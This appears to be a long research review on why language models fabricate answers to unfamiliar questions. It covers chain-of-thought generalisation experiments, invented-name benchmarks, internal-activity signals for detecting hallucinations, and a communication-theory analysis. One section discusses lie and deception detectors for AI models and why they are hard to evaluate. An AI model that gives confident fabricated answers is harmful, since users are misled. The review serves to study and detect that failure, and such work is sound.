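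Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. If those steps follow general rules, they should still work when the rules appear in a new combination. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that models mostly reproduce patterns of reasoning from their training data. They trained small models from scratch so they would know exactly what the training data contained.

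The tasks use strings of letters and two operations. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. To apply F1 and then F2 to APPL, a model should write NCCY as the intermediate step and CCYN as the answer.

In one experiment, models trained on F1 then F2, F2 then F1, and F2 twice were tested on F1 twice. They had seen F1 in both positions, so only the combination was new. They always got the first step right, but only 0.01% of their final answers were correct. Given APPL, for example, the first step produces NCCY and the second should produce APPL again, because shifting each letter by 13 places twice restores it. The models tended to continue as if the second operation were F2, which gives CCYN.

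Another test produced the opposite mismatch. Models that had learned only F1 then F2 had to apply F2 then F1, and they got every answer right but every intermediate step wrong. They had applied the operations in the order they learned, which gives the same result for these two operations. When Zhao and colleagues added string reversal, for which order does matter, accuracy on the swapped order was zero. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the written steps are sound, and a model can also write sound steps and still get the answer wrong.

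After training only on four-letter strings, the models also got no three-letter or five-letter strings right, and they tended to add or drop letters so that the output had four. Random noise in the prompt lowered accuracy too, but that result is harder to interpret because deleting or overwriting a letter can remove information the answer depends on.

Some of the other failures were unavoidable. In the most extreme tests, the training data never included F1, so the models had no way to learn what it does, and a person would have failed too. The models should have abstained, but nothing in the training data taught them to. Their failure to apply F1 twice is much more informative because they had practised both steps.

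Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem that limits the error on new inputs:

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + a sampling term

*B* is the largest possible loss on one example, and Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which runs from 0 to 1. As Δ grows, the theorem allows more error but doesn't imply that more will occur. If none of the test inputs could appear in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2*B*. Since the loss can't exceed *B*, the theorem then rules out neither complete failure nor complete success.

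Among the models trained from scratch, which had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, the larger ones failed in much the same way as the smaller ones. This helps address the objection that small models trained on letter puzzles may not represent large ones. Zhao and colleagues also finetuned two pretrained models on the puzzles. On new combinations of known operations, Llama 3 8B got 8.5% right and Qwen3 14B got 0.01%. After training on two-step problems, both failed almost completely on problems with one step or three.

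These results weaken the objection about size, at least up to 14 billion parameters, but they don't answer a related objection about variety. However capable a model is, if it is trained on only two or three combinations, it can get a perfect training score by memorising each one as a whole. Commercial models train on a vast range of problems, which makes memorising each one less practical. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, models generally learned a new kind of problem quickly when it made up about 1.5 of every 10,000 examples in further training.

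Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, obtained a much more favourable result on a similar task. They finetuned Qwen3 4B to perform five operations on strings of symbols, such as reversal and rotation, and tested it on longer chains than those in the finetuning data.

| Training | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
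|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, with written reasoning | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three-step chains, with written reasoning | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three-step chains, answer only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

No nine-step chain appeared in the finetuning data, so Δ is 1 here as well, at least relative to finetuning. The model still solved 79% of nine-step chains when it wrote out its reasoning. Even the model finetuned only on single operations could usually combine three. In another test, one operation appeared only in single-step examples. Accuracy on nine-step chains was still 67% to 87%, depending on the operation.

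Liang and colleagues explain this by noting that each step is familiar. If a model gets each step wrong 2% of the time, a nine-step chain can fail at most 9 × 2% = 18% of the time. Their main theorem generalises this argument, showing that the error on the whole task is at most the sum of the errors on the steps times a constant that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

Errors grew somewhat faster with chain length than they would if the error rate per step stayed constant. Accuracy was 99.3% on three-step chains and 79.3% on nine-step chains, which implies error rates of about 0.2% and 2.5% per step if all steps in a chain are equally likely to fail. Steps in longer chains seem to be harder partly because they require keeping track of progress. Average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85% to 68% when the written reasoning no longer listed the remaining operations and the current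 string.

The two papers differ more on what a model learns from a given set of examples than on reasoning in general. Five operations allow 125 three-step sequences, so learning each operation separately is probably easier than memorising every sequence. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the models saw three sequences. The number of combinations seems the most likely reason for the different results, but no one has yet run the same models on both tasks while varying only that number.

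### Invented names with the facts supplied

In PhantomBench, a model has nothing true to report about an invented festival. If the prompt includes a document about the festival, the model should be able to answer from it, and any remaining errors must come from how the model reads or reasons. Two projects use this idea to separate errors caused by missing knowledge from errors in reasoning.

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built two matching collections of more than 6,000 documents each for *SynthWorlds*. The facts and sentences have the same structure in both, but one uses real names and the other invented ones. One question in the first collection is who the city where the actor Ryan Reynolds was born is named after. The city is Vancouver and the answer is George Vancouver. In the second, Reynolds becomes Derek Veylan, the city becomes Metronis and the answer becomes Altheon Metronis.

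Gu and colleagues define the knowledge advantage gap as

KA = *P*ᵣ − *P*ₛ

where *P*ᵣ is a model's performance with real names and *P*ₛ its performance with synthetic ones. Without documents, *P*ₛ should be close to zero on these questions, since nobody could know where Derek Veylan was born. The gap then measures how much the model gains from memory. If documents supplied everything that memory does, giving the model access to them should close the gap. Access improved performance in both worlds and sometimes narrowed the gap, but didn't eliminate it. The models first had to find the right documents, however, so some of the remaining gap could come from searching and not from reasoning.

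In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by putting the relevant text in the prompt. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of every text by replacing its names, dates and numbers. Rules kept each version coherent, for example by ensuring that the numbers of injured and dead still added up to the total casualties.

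All nine models tested did worse on the fictitious texts, though most of their answers were still correct. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, which means its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%, a factor of about 1.8. GPT-OSS 120B fell from 93.7% to 90.3%. OLMo 3 7B Think had the largest overall drop, from 80.9% to 75.6%.

The drop was larger on questions that required reasoning and had a different answer in the fictitious version, with every model losing between 6.5 and 8.1 points. Models tended to lose the most on questions that called for inference other than arithmetic or working with dates, where one model lost 15.7 points. GPT-OSS 20B answered more questions correctly at its medium reasoning setting than at its low setting in both versions, but the gap between the versions remained. Its accuracy fell again at the high setting.

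Tighidet and colleagues found that only 1.0% to 3.2% of models' wrong answers to altered reasoning questions matched the correct answer to the original question. This suggests that models rarely recite the real answer instead of reading the altered text. Familiar names evidently help models reason in some less direct way. Invented names may be harder to keep track of because they split into more tokens, but the experiment doesn't identify the cause.

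The low rate of recitation is less surprising because the fictitious texts contain no familiar names to trigger the original answer. The altered feathers riddle, by contrast, keeps almost all of the original wording. Tighidet and colleagues came closer to this case when they replaced only some of the names and numbers. For the three models they discuss in most detail, accuracy fell as the share of replaced items rose towards 50%, then partly recovered as the share approached 100%. Half-altered texts were therefore harder than wholly invented ones, probably because the remaining real names prompted the models to recall facts that conflicted with the text.

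## Whether a model's internal signals warn of an unfamiliar input

If a model's internal activity changes when an input is unfamiliar, developers might use that change to catch a fabricated answer before a user reads it. But an unusual input, an uncertain model and a false answer can each occur without the others.

In the post *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector*, Mistral 7B correctly answered an arithmetic problem in which a user has 10 "qubiots", an invented word, and spends 3. The table compares this answer with two false answers to ordinary questions.

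| Case | Unusual input? | Uncertain model? | False answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B subtracts 3 qubiots from 10 | Yes | Probably not | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 gives three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday | No | Yes | Yes |
| A model confidently repeats a common misconception | No | No | Yes |

A detector for unusual inputs would flag the question about qubiots but miss both false answers, the birthday and the misconception. A detector for uncertainty would catch the birthday but not the misconception.

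### Four common signals

The simplest signal is the probability of the likeliest next token:

*M* = maxᵢ *p*ᵢ

A low *M* means that no token stands out. Classifiers tend to be less confident on unusual inputs, so researchers also use *M* to look for OOD inputs. An answer has many tokens, so a detector has to combine their *M* values, for instance by taking the lowest.

Entropy takes the whole distribution into account:

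*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

If four tokens have a probability of 25% each, *H* is ln 4, or about 1.39. If one token has 97% and the other three have 1% each, *H* is about 0.17.

Both measures detect uncertainty about the next token, which is often only uncertainty about wording. A model that has learned a fact may still divide its probability between "big" and "large", but a made-up answer can consist mostly of predictable tokens. When Gemma 3 placed the invented Delta Air crash in North Tarrytown, New York, probably only the first token or two of the place name were uncertain, and "New York" was then easy to predict. An average over the whole answer would hide that uncertainty. Finetuning can also make a model's probabilities less well calibrated than they were after pretraining.

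Semantic entropy removes the problem of wording. A program samples several answers to the same question, groups those with the same meaning, and computes

*H*ₛ = −Σ *P*(*c*) log *P*(*c*)

where *P*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*. Ten different sentences naming Paris as the capital of France form one group, so *H*ₛ is zero. DeepSeek-V3's three dates form three groups, which gives ln 3, or about 1.10.

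This measure misses a fabrication if the model repeats it every time. That could happen when the model mistakes an invented term for a real one, or when its default guess is almost always the same answer. For example, a model finetuned on unfamiliar questions whose answer was always B would presumably learn to answer B confidently whenever it lacked the knowledge.

The fourth signal, the Mahalanobis distance, compares a layer's activity with its activity on training data:

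*D* = √((*h* − μ)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*h* − μ))

Here *h* is the list of numbers the layer produces, μ is the average list for the training data, and *C* describes how those numbers normally vary together. A gap of 10 from the average counts as a distance of 1 in a direction where activity has a standard deviation of 10, but as a distance of 10 where the standard deviation is 1.

This measure detects unusual activity even if the model is confident. But a name such as "levamisole dermatitis" has familiar parts and may produce fairly ordinary activity, in which case the measure would not flag a confident description of it. The measure also requires access to the model's internal activity and a sample of its training data, which outsiders rarely have.

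### Concentrated activity on harder inputs

Another possible signal needs no training data for comparison. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, measured how far a model's activity is concentrated in a few numbers. Their main measure, Top-*k* energy, is

*S*ₖ(*h*) = (sum of *h*ᵢ² over the largest *k*% of the numbers) / (sum of *h*ᵢ² over all of them)

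In the list 3, 1, 1, 1, the largest quarter of the numbers holds 9/12, or 75%, of the energy, compared with 25% in the list 1, 1, 1, 1. A higher share means sparser activity. The measurement was taken in the last layer at the final token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Most of the models were versions of Qwen 2.5, with 1.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters, and the others were Llama models.

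Activity became sparser in all four of their comparisons:

- On 500 maths problems, sparsity in Qwen 2.5 7B had a correlation above 0.89 with the five levels of difficulty. A sample of 10,000 other problems showed the same trend.
- On multiple-choice questions, sparsity rose as the number of options grew from 10 to 15 and then 20.
- When a supplied text contradicted what Qwen 2.5 3B had learned, the top 5% of numbers held about 6 percentage points more of the energy.
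- Longer background texts, from about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, produced sparser activity, mainly in the final layers.

Despite the paper's title, these comparisons vary difficulty more than distance from the training data. A hard maths problem can closely resemble problems a model has trained on. Adding options or background text also lengthens the prompt, so length might explain part of the trend.

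Jin and colleagues came closer to testing distance with small models trained from scratch on artificial facts. The facts followed hidden rules, so some facts missing from the training data could still be worked out. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the top 5% of numbers held 29.6% of the energy for facts from the training data, 30.1% for unseen facts that took one or two steps to derive, and 29.8% for those that took at least three. The smaller models showed no consistent order.

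A difference of half a percentage point is far too small to flag a single question as unfamiliar. The facts with the shortest derivations also produced the sparsest activity. Those facts were harder because several answers often fitted the same question, so the sparsity may have reflected ambiguity rather than distance.

During training, the top 5% share first rose from 27.5% to about 32%, then fell to about 28% while accuracy stayed high. Jin and colleagues suggest that a model first picks out a few useful features and later spreads its activity more widely for patterns it has mastered. Its activity would stay sparse on unfamiliar inputs because it has not completed the second stage for them.

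The paper raises the possibilities that activity is unusually dense or extremely sparse during a hallucination, and proposes the question for future work. The earlier results don't settle it, because a question about what an invented term means isn't hard in the way a competition maths problem is.

### More features on misspelled inputs

Suresh and colleagues moved inputs gradually away from the training data by raising the share of misspelled words in simple stories from zero to 100%. They counted how many sparse-autoencoder features were active anywhere in each text. In a middle layer of their small model, the count rose almost linearly, by nearly 30% in total. Llama 3.1 8B also activated more features as typos in exam questions increased.

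This result may be compatible with the finding that activity becomes sparser, because the two groups measured different things. Jin and colleagues measured how unevenly energy is spread over the raw activation values at one token in the last layer, while Suresh and colleagues counted distinct features over a whole text in an earlier layer. Each misspelling could activate a few unusual features of its own, which would raise the total even if activity at any one token stayed concentrated.

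Suresh and colleagues also combined two signs of unusual activity in an energy score:

*F*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²/*s* + Σᵢ *z*ᵢ log((1 − *p*ᵢ)/*p*ᵢ)

The first term is the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the activity *x*, divided by its typical error *s*. In the second term, *z*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* and *p*ᵢ is the share of the autoencoder's training examples on which that feature was active. A feature active on 1% of examples has a weight of ln 99, or about 4.6, and one active on half of them has a weight of zero. The score is high when the autoencoder reconstructs the activity poorly or uses rare features to do so.

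The score can help select training texts. Finetuning the small model on the highest-scoring 30% of texts led to a final loss more than 3% lower than finetuning on the lowest-scoring 10%.

The signal would be less useful as a warning of false answers. Llama 3.1 8B still got about half of the lightly misspelled exam questions right, so an alarm that blocked all of those answers would block about as many correct ones as wrong ones. Typos also differ a good deal from invented names such as "Battle for Wagner", which consist of ordinary words.

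### Whether a detector works in another language or domain

Researchers can train a classifier on a model's true and false answers instead of looking for unusual activity. But the classifier may learn something specific to its training questions. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested this with six models that can answer in both English and Arabic.

The study used 772 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, in English and in Arabic translation, and a separate set of Arabic questions called HalluScore. GPT-4o labelled each answer as true or hallucinated. The detector's inputs were how the model's activity changed from layer to layer, how its attention changed, and how probable its chosen tokens were.

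The table gives the results for three of the models. A score of 50 is no better than chance, and 100 means separating true answers from hallucinated ones perfectly.

| Detector trained on → tested on | Aya 23 8B | Phi-4-mini | Silma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → English | 82.9 | 67.3 | 70.0 |
| Arabic → English | 57.3 | 66.0 | 43.9 |
| Arabic → Arabic | 76.0 | 77.6 | 78.9 |
| English → Arabic | 73.4 | 78.0 | 43.3 |
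| HalluScore → HalluScore | 79.8 | 57.0 | 63.2 |
| Arabic → HalluScore | 86.5 | 71.8 | 65.7 |

Detectors transferred well between languages for Phi-4-mini but scored below chance for Silma. For Aya, they transferred in only one direction. A developer who has validated a detector in English therefore can't assume it will work in Arabic, even for the same model.

The tests also made transfer easier than it might be in practice. Alansari and colleagues rescaled the measurements separately for each language, because Arabic tokens tend to have lower probabilities. Rescaling this way requires a batch of answers in the new language, which a developer may not have when the first Arabic-speaking user arrives.

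For four of the six models, a detector trained on the Arabic misconceptions did better on HalluScore than one trained on HalluScore itself. Alansari and colleagues suggest that HalluScore is a noisier training set. The comparison is fragile, though. Phi-4-mini's published scores imply that only nine of its 206 test answers were correct, so a few different answers could have changed its result considerably.

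Information from inside the layers was the most useful of the three kinds, and token probabilities were the least consistent. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports that a detector's accuracy depends heavily on which layer it reads, and that combining layers can avoid the loss of accuracy from choosing a poor one.

TruthfulQA consists largely of questions about misconceptions, so these detectors were mostly tested on false answers to ordinary questions. Even the best scores don't show that a detector would flag a description of an invented festival.

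### Unfamiliar statements and stable judgements

Unfamiliar text can also affect which statements about familiar things a model judges true. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 open models whether statements about cities, medicines and word meanings were true, then asked again with 100 other statements before each question.

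Some of the added statements came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Dies and colleagues measured

ρ = true statements accepted before but not after / true statements accepted before

For cities, the median ρ was 27% after the fictional statements and 51% to 53% after the invented ones. For word meanings, it was 34% after the fictional statements and 49% to 67% after the invented ones. The difference was less clear for medicines.

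A model might treat a hundred sentences about nonexistent cities as a cue that the conversation is not about the real world. It could then reasonably answer that a statement is neither true nor false, and that answer counted as no longer accepting the statement. But the fictional statements had less effect, even though they should have given a similar cue, so unfamiliarity probably matters in some way.

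The internal version of the test gave much smaller effects, below 8% in every domain. In this version, a classifier learned to recognise true statements from a model's activity, and the researchers then retrained it with the invented statements labelled as true. The model never read the invented statements before judging the real ones, so the small effects don't show that a model's internal activity stays stable after it reads unfamiliar text.

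### Whether models register that they are guessing

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, claims that models register their fabrications as guesses. He compares a model to a student who doesn't know who invented the cotton gin and writes a confident essay crediting Thomas Edison. He objects to the word "hallucination" because it suggests madness or an incomprehensible failure, whereas the student is just trying to get marks.

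Alexander's evidence is that features related to deception become active while a model hallucinates. He considered calling hallucinations lies, but the model has no better answer to conceal, so he describes its output as a real best guess that it "knows" is probably wrong.

The evidence probably comes from *Representation Engineering* (2023), which Alexander discussed in an earlier post, *The Road To Honest AI*. He wrote there that the internal pattern for honesty goes down whenever a model hallucinates, but the paper makes a much weaker claim.

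Researchers told a model to be honest or dishonest and found a direction in its internal activity that separated the two cases with over 90% accuracy. They then built a lie detector by adding up, at each token, how far the activity in 20 middle layers pointed towards dishonesty. They report that the detector could identify hallucinations as well as deliberate falsehoods, but they base this on examples and give no rate. The detector also responded when a model merely discussed lying, and they left a full evaluation to later research.

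The paper's other evidence for dishonesty comes from TruthfulQA, where a reading of Llama 2's internal activity picked the right answer more often than the model's ordinary output did. The researchers conclude that the model often had the truth available and gave a common misconception anyway. This can't explain a false answer about an invented festival, because the model has no true information about the festival.

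*Is this lie detector really just a lie detector* offers a better test of invented things. Its author trained a similar detector on Mistral 7B and compared ordinary questions, such as the ingredients of a Caesar salad, with unanswerable ones, such as the ingredients of a "Grinmoss Potion". The detector separated the two kinds well across 143 questions. The difference shrank when the author kept only questions such as who wrote or painted something, which sound less like requests for fiction.

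But the detector also responded to many things that were not lies or hallucinations:

- Fictional stories that a user had asked for.
- Correct code for printing "do as i say" ten times, though it responded much less to the same program with "hello world".
- The correct answer to the sum about qubiots.
- Negative answers, and statements that the model has no personal preferences.

The author suggests that the detector responds whenever a model does something other than recall facts. Adding fiction to the detector's training data stopped the false alarms on stories but not those on reasoning and code. In the salad and potion comparison, the strange name and the false answer always occurred together, so the detector may have responded to either. The strange name seems more likely, because the detector also responded to the qubiots, where the answer was right.

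The detector also missed some fabrications. When Mistral described the cultural significance of a nonexistent "Phelgon Festival", the detector responded only weakly at first and detected the fabrication later in a longer answer.

Later work on deception gives more reason to be cautious about calling such a signal a sign of lying. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that earlier tests often failed to separate deception from a lack of knowledge. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and don't yet have them. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog cites earlier evidence that detectors trained on one type of lie often fail on others. It suggests this may be partly because researchers trained them on lies the model would not have produced itself.

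A weaker version of Alexander's claim has better support. In many models, internal activity differs between familiar and unfamiliar names, so it can indicate that an answer is a guess. But this information doesn't necessarily affect the model's output, as with the models in Brzezinka's study that never declined a question.

Alexander's objection to the word "hallucination" doesn't depend on lie detectors, because grading that rewards guesses is enough to make the comparison with a student reasonable. "Guess" describes the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave well, but it fits less well when a model falsely recognises an invented person or gives the usual answer to an altered riddle. In those cases, the model may process the question much as it would one it can answer, with no internal signal that the answer is a guess.

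## Can transactional models of communication explain fabricated answers?

The explanations so far attribute false answers to the model or its training. But an answer is also part of a conversation, and conversations between people can go wrong even when everyone remembers the facts correctly. Communication theorists have studied such failures since the 1940s, and researchers have begun to apply their ideas to chatbots.

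Suppose a user asks who gave the opening speech at the 1987 Lindqvist Conference on Tidal Law. No such conference took place, but the language model names a Norwegian judge and summarises the speech. Someone applying a transactional model of communication, in which participants create meaning together by interpreting cues, would look for the cause of this fabrication in how the user and the language model interpreted each other.

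### From sending messages to creating meaning

Claude Shannon published the best-known early model of communication in 1948, and Warren Weaver helped popularise it. A source produces a message, a transmitter turns it into a signal, and the signal travels through a channel to a receiver, which turns it back into a message for its destination. Noise in the channel, such as crackling on a telephone line, can garble the signal. Communication fails when the message that arrives differs from the one sent. Shannon treated meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem, as Fenoglio (2026) notes in *Asymmetric Communication*, so in his model a telephone line that carries a lie without distortion is working perfectly.

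Wilbur Schramm added feedback and experience in 1954. In his model, one person encodes an idea in signs, such as words, and another decodes the signs and replies. The reply is feedback, which lets the first person notice a misunderstanding and try again. Each person also has a field of experience, which includes past experiences, attitudes and beliefs. A message has to fall where the two fields overlap to be decoded accurately, so someone who has never heard of aeroplanes can't accurately decode a message about one.

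In Schramm's model, communication can fail because of noise, because the two people use signs differently, because their fields don't overlap enough, or because the original idea was wrong. The answer about the conference fits the last case, but the model starts with an idea the source already has and doesn't explain how the source came to have a wrong one.

Dean Barnlund (1970), in *A Transactional Model of Communication*, argued that people invent meanings and assign them to things, including messages, and he rejected the assumption that meaning exists before people communicate. A flag or a traffic signal, for example, has no meaning of its own. A message limits the meanings a person can give it without determining a single one. Each person also interprets and produces cues at the same time, so Barnlund kept the words "sender" and "receiver" only as labels for the analyst's point of view.

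Sereno and Mortensen (1970) included the essay in their collection *Foundations of Communications Theory*. It describes three kinds of cue:

- Public cues are parts of the surroundings that everyone present can perceive and nobody in the conversation created, such as the furniture.
- Private cues reach only one person, such as a pain in the chest or the words in a magazine that nobody else is reading.
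- Behavioural cues are what the participants themselves do and say, including gestures and tone.

In the essay's main example, a patient, Mr A, is waiting for his doctor in a clinic. A faint smell of antiseptic strengthens his confidence in the doctor. He can't make sense of a Miró print on the wall, and he clumsily drops his magazine. Mr A gives each cue a positive, neutral or negative value, depending on his past successes and failures and his current needs.

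Dr B then comes in, holds out a hand and asks, "How are you?" On a street corner this would be an ordinary greeting. In a clinic it could also be a sign of sympathy that needs no answer, or a request for Mr A's symptoms, especially if the doctor hesitated slightly before asking. Mr A has to consider the setting, the doctor's manner and the words before he can reply sensibly.

On this account, communication works when people stay open to all available cues and keep revising their interpretations until they fit together. Barnlund attributes what other fields call a communication breakdown or an error of judgment to "communicative negligence", which presumably means failing to do this.

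Barnlund had already rejected the view that communication is only a transfer of ideas from a sender to a receiver, so showing that a conversation with a chatbot is more than that is no objection to him. To argue against the transactional explanation, a critic has to show that interpretation leaves something unexplained, however broadly or loosely the participants share it. The table applies all three models to the question about the conference.

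| Model | Communication succeeds when | The conference question |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon and Weaver | The message that arrives matches the one sent | Success: the question and the answer both arrive letter for letter |
| Schramm | The other participant decodes the message as intended, using shared experience | Mixed: the language model can decode the wording but has no experience of the conference |
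| Barnlund | The participants reach interpretations that fit all the available cues | Unclear: it depends on whether the unfamiliarity of the name counts as a cue |

### A proposal for chatbot design

*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) suggested using the transactional model to design interfaces for language models. The paper examines the gap between a user's goal and a prompt that would achieve it. A user who types "Write a toast for Taylor" will probably get something generic, because the prompt leaves out that Taylor is a close friend who is retiring and plays golf. Users may not know what the model can do, how to instruct it, or what a good result would look like.

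Earlier designers of language interfaces mostly relied on recipient design, the idea that speakers adapt their words to their listeners. This works only if each side keeps track of what the other thinks and knows. Subramonyam and colleagues expect that building an AI system that can do this for individual users will take a lot of development and testing. The transactional model requires less precision at the start because it treats misunderstanding as normal and gives participants ways to repair it. Subramonyam and colleagues give the example of the ChatGPT feature that lets users edit an earlier prompt.

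The paper makes this suggestion in part of one paragraph, in a list of open questions that includes several other theories of communication, and does not test it. But one of its design principles goes further, treating an error as a breakdown in a joint system of user and model that the two have to repair together.

That is a sensible way to describe the toast, because the user can supply the missing details. It fits the conference less well, because the question of who gave the speech has no answer for the user to supply. Subramonyam and colleagues list hallucination among problems with the usability of models' output, but they don't use the transactional model to explain it.

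Barnlund's definition would exclude the language model because it covers only acts in which meaning develops "within human beings". The essay also contrasts people with mechanical systems, which produce the same output whenever the same input recurs and can't revise their own programming. A chatbot is harder to classify because the program draws tokens at random, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. But the probabilities it draws from stay essentially the same for a given prompt, and talking to the model doesn't ordinarily change its parameters.

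Pütz and Esposito (2024), in *Performance without understanding*, describe how little of a conversation a chatbot retains. If a user writes A, the model answers B, and the user then writes C, the model receives the combined text A + B + C. It processes the whole text again with each new message. If the chatbot keeps notes about the user between conversations, the program can add those to the text too.

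Barnlund wrote about people, but his transactional model could also apply to language models, which respond to many cues in a prompt. The argument below therefore assumes that a language model can be a participant in communication.

### The case against the transactional explanation

One can reconstruct a case against the transactional explanation from the experiments on finetuning and internal features:

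1. A transactional model explains a failure by how the participants interpret cues during an exchange.
2. A language model can interpret a question about an invented conference correctly and still make up the answer.
3. With every word of the conversation held fixed, changing the language model's finetuning labels or internal features can change whether it makes up an answer.
4. If something changes the answer while the exchange stays the same, part of the cause lies outside the exchange.
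5. Therefore, part of the cause of fabricated answers lies outside the exchange, and a transactional model can't fully explain them.

The second premise depends on what counts as interpreting a question correctly. A reasonable test is whether the model gives the kind of answer the question asks for. When asked where the invented Delta Air crash happened, Gemma 3 named a town in New York. DeepSeek-V3 answered a question about a birthday with dates. Both answers were wrong, but neither model seems to have misread the question.

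Pütz and Esposito give an example of a real misreading. They told ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke." The chatbot interpreted "it" as the violin and offered sympathy. The user had meant the bottle, and writing "the bottle" instead of "it" would have prevented the mistake. Rewording the conference question could not help in the same way, because its meaning was already clear.

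A defender of Barnlund can object that the model failed to respond to a cue. Many models have internal features that respond to unfamiliar names. Like Mr A's pain, these features affect one participant and are hidden from the other. If a model detects an unfamiliar name and answers anyway, that would be communicative negligence. This description fits the models in Brzezinka's study that never declined a question.

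The description still doesn't explain why one model responds to the cue and another doesn't. It also doesn't cover cases where a model falsely recognises an invented name, because the model may then have no signal of unfamiliarity to respond to.

The third premise is the best supported. A language model gives an answer *y* with a probability that can be written as

*P*(*y* | *x*; θ)

where *x* is all the text the model receives, including earlier turns and any hidden instructions from the developer, and θ stands for the model's parameters. Unlike a conversation in a clinic, *x* can be repeated exactly. Kang and colleagues changed θ by giving unfamiliar finetuning questions different labels, and one version of the model then produced false answers where another produced "I don't know". Lindsey and colleagues left θ alone and altered internal features while the model ran, which was enough to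 make it name a sport for the unknown Michael Batkin.

The same expression limits what the argument can prove, because changing *x* while θ stays fixed also changes the answer. The exchange is therefore part of the cause too. Both effects can be large. In PhantomBench, Gemma 3 12B hallucinated about ten times as often as Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions, but its rate also depended heavily on what was asked. A theory based only on the model or only on the conversation would miss one of these differences.

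### Training as a field of experience

A better reply is to accept the experiments but dispute the fourth premise, by treating training as the language model's field of experience. Neither Schramm nor Barnlund confined communication to the words people exchange. Barnlund wrote that people link cues to all their past experience, and that earlier successes and failures affect how much they value each cue. Reinforcement learning does something similar when rewards make a model more likely to answer or to abstain. On this view, an out-of-distribution input is one outside the experience the participants share.

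The sociologist Elena Esposito's *Answer engines and other communication partners* (2026) supports this wider view of the exchange. It describes a chatbot's output as the combined result of three human contributions: the training data, the finetuning and the user's prompt. The people who wrote the training text and those who rated the model's answers would then be earlier participants in the same conversation. If so, changing the finetuning labels changes the exchange after all.

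The reply does show that the fourth premise relies on a narrow meaning of "exchange". Whether to use the wider meaning is partly a matter of choice. But an explanation of fabricated answers should also help predict them, and the concept of a field of experience is less useful for this.

Schramm's model implies that a message about something outside a person's experience will not get through properly. A person who hears about the Lindqvist Conference for the first time might ask what it was, admit to not knowing, or invent a speaker. Shared experience is missing in all three cases, so its absence can't determine which response the person gives. An account of hallucination mainly has to explain why one response occurs rather than another, since only the third is a hallucination.

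The finetuned versions of Llama 2 show the problem because they shared the same pretraining but responded differently to unfamiliar questions. The field of experience can account for this difference if it includes the finetuning labels. However, the prediction then depends on knowing which response did best on unfamiliar examples during finetuning, which is the default-guess explanation. That explanation also correctly predicted how a model would divide its probability among multiple-choice options, and nothing in Schramm or Barnlund leads to such a precise prediction.

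Changes to internal features are harder still to fit into the transactional model, because they leave both the conversation and the training history as they were. The defender could compare them to a drug that alters a person's judgement mid-conversation. The comparison is fair, but it moves the explanation from the participants' experience to the process that turns cues into a response. Barnlund called that process "still largely unfathomed" in 1970 and did not try to describe it. The model therefore lacks an account of the process that an explanation of fabrication has to describe.

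Lack of overlap doesn't reliably predict when a model will fabricate either. It is neither necessary, since Claude 3.5 Haiku fabricated an answer about Andrej Karpathy, whose name it recognised, nor sufficient, since Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever treated invented festivals as real. If missing overlap were the main cause, one would expect the strangest names to cause the most fabrication, but in PhantomBench they caused slightly less.

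A more specific version of the theory could avoid some of these problems. For instance, it might assume that a participant who lacks an interpretation falls back on whatever response earlier partners rewarded. This version would make a testable prediction that models fabricate after training that rewards guessing and abstain after training that rewards abstention. However, it would largely restate the default guess. Describing fabrication as communication is compatible with the mechanisms inside the model, but at present it adds little to the predictions researchers can already make from those mechanisms.

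### What the exchange explains

The transactional view is more useful for explaining how a question encourages a false answer. Dr B's "How are you?" means different things on a street corner and in a clinic. Similarly, a user who asks who gave the opening speech gives a cue that there was a speech, and therefore a conference. Asking whether the conference took place would give no such cue. Jung and Gonen proposed the same effect to explain part of PhantomBench's results.

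The effect can build up over several turns. Once the model has named a Norwegian judge, the name becomes part of its next input. The user may then ask about the judge's views on fishing rights, which presupposes that the judge gave the speech. Each reply becomes a cue for the other participant, and together they may produce a detailed account of an event that never happened. Barnlund's picture of two people continually interpreting each other fits this exchange better than the transmission model does, but it doesn't explain why the language model invented a name to begin with.

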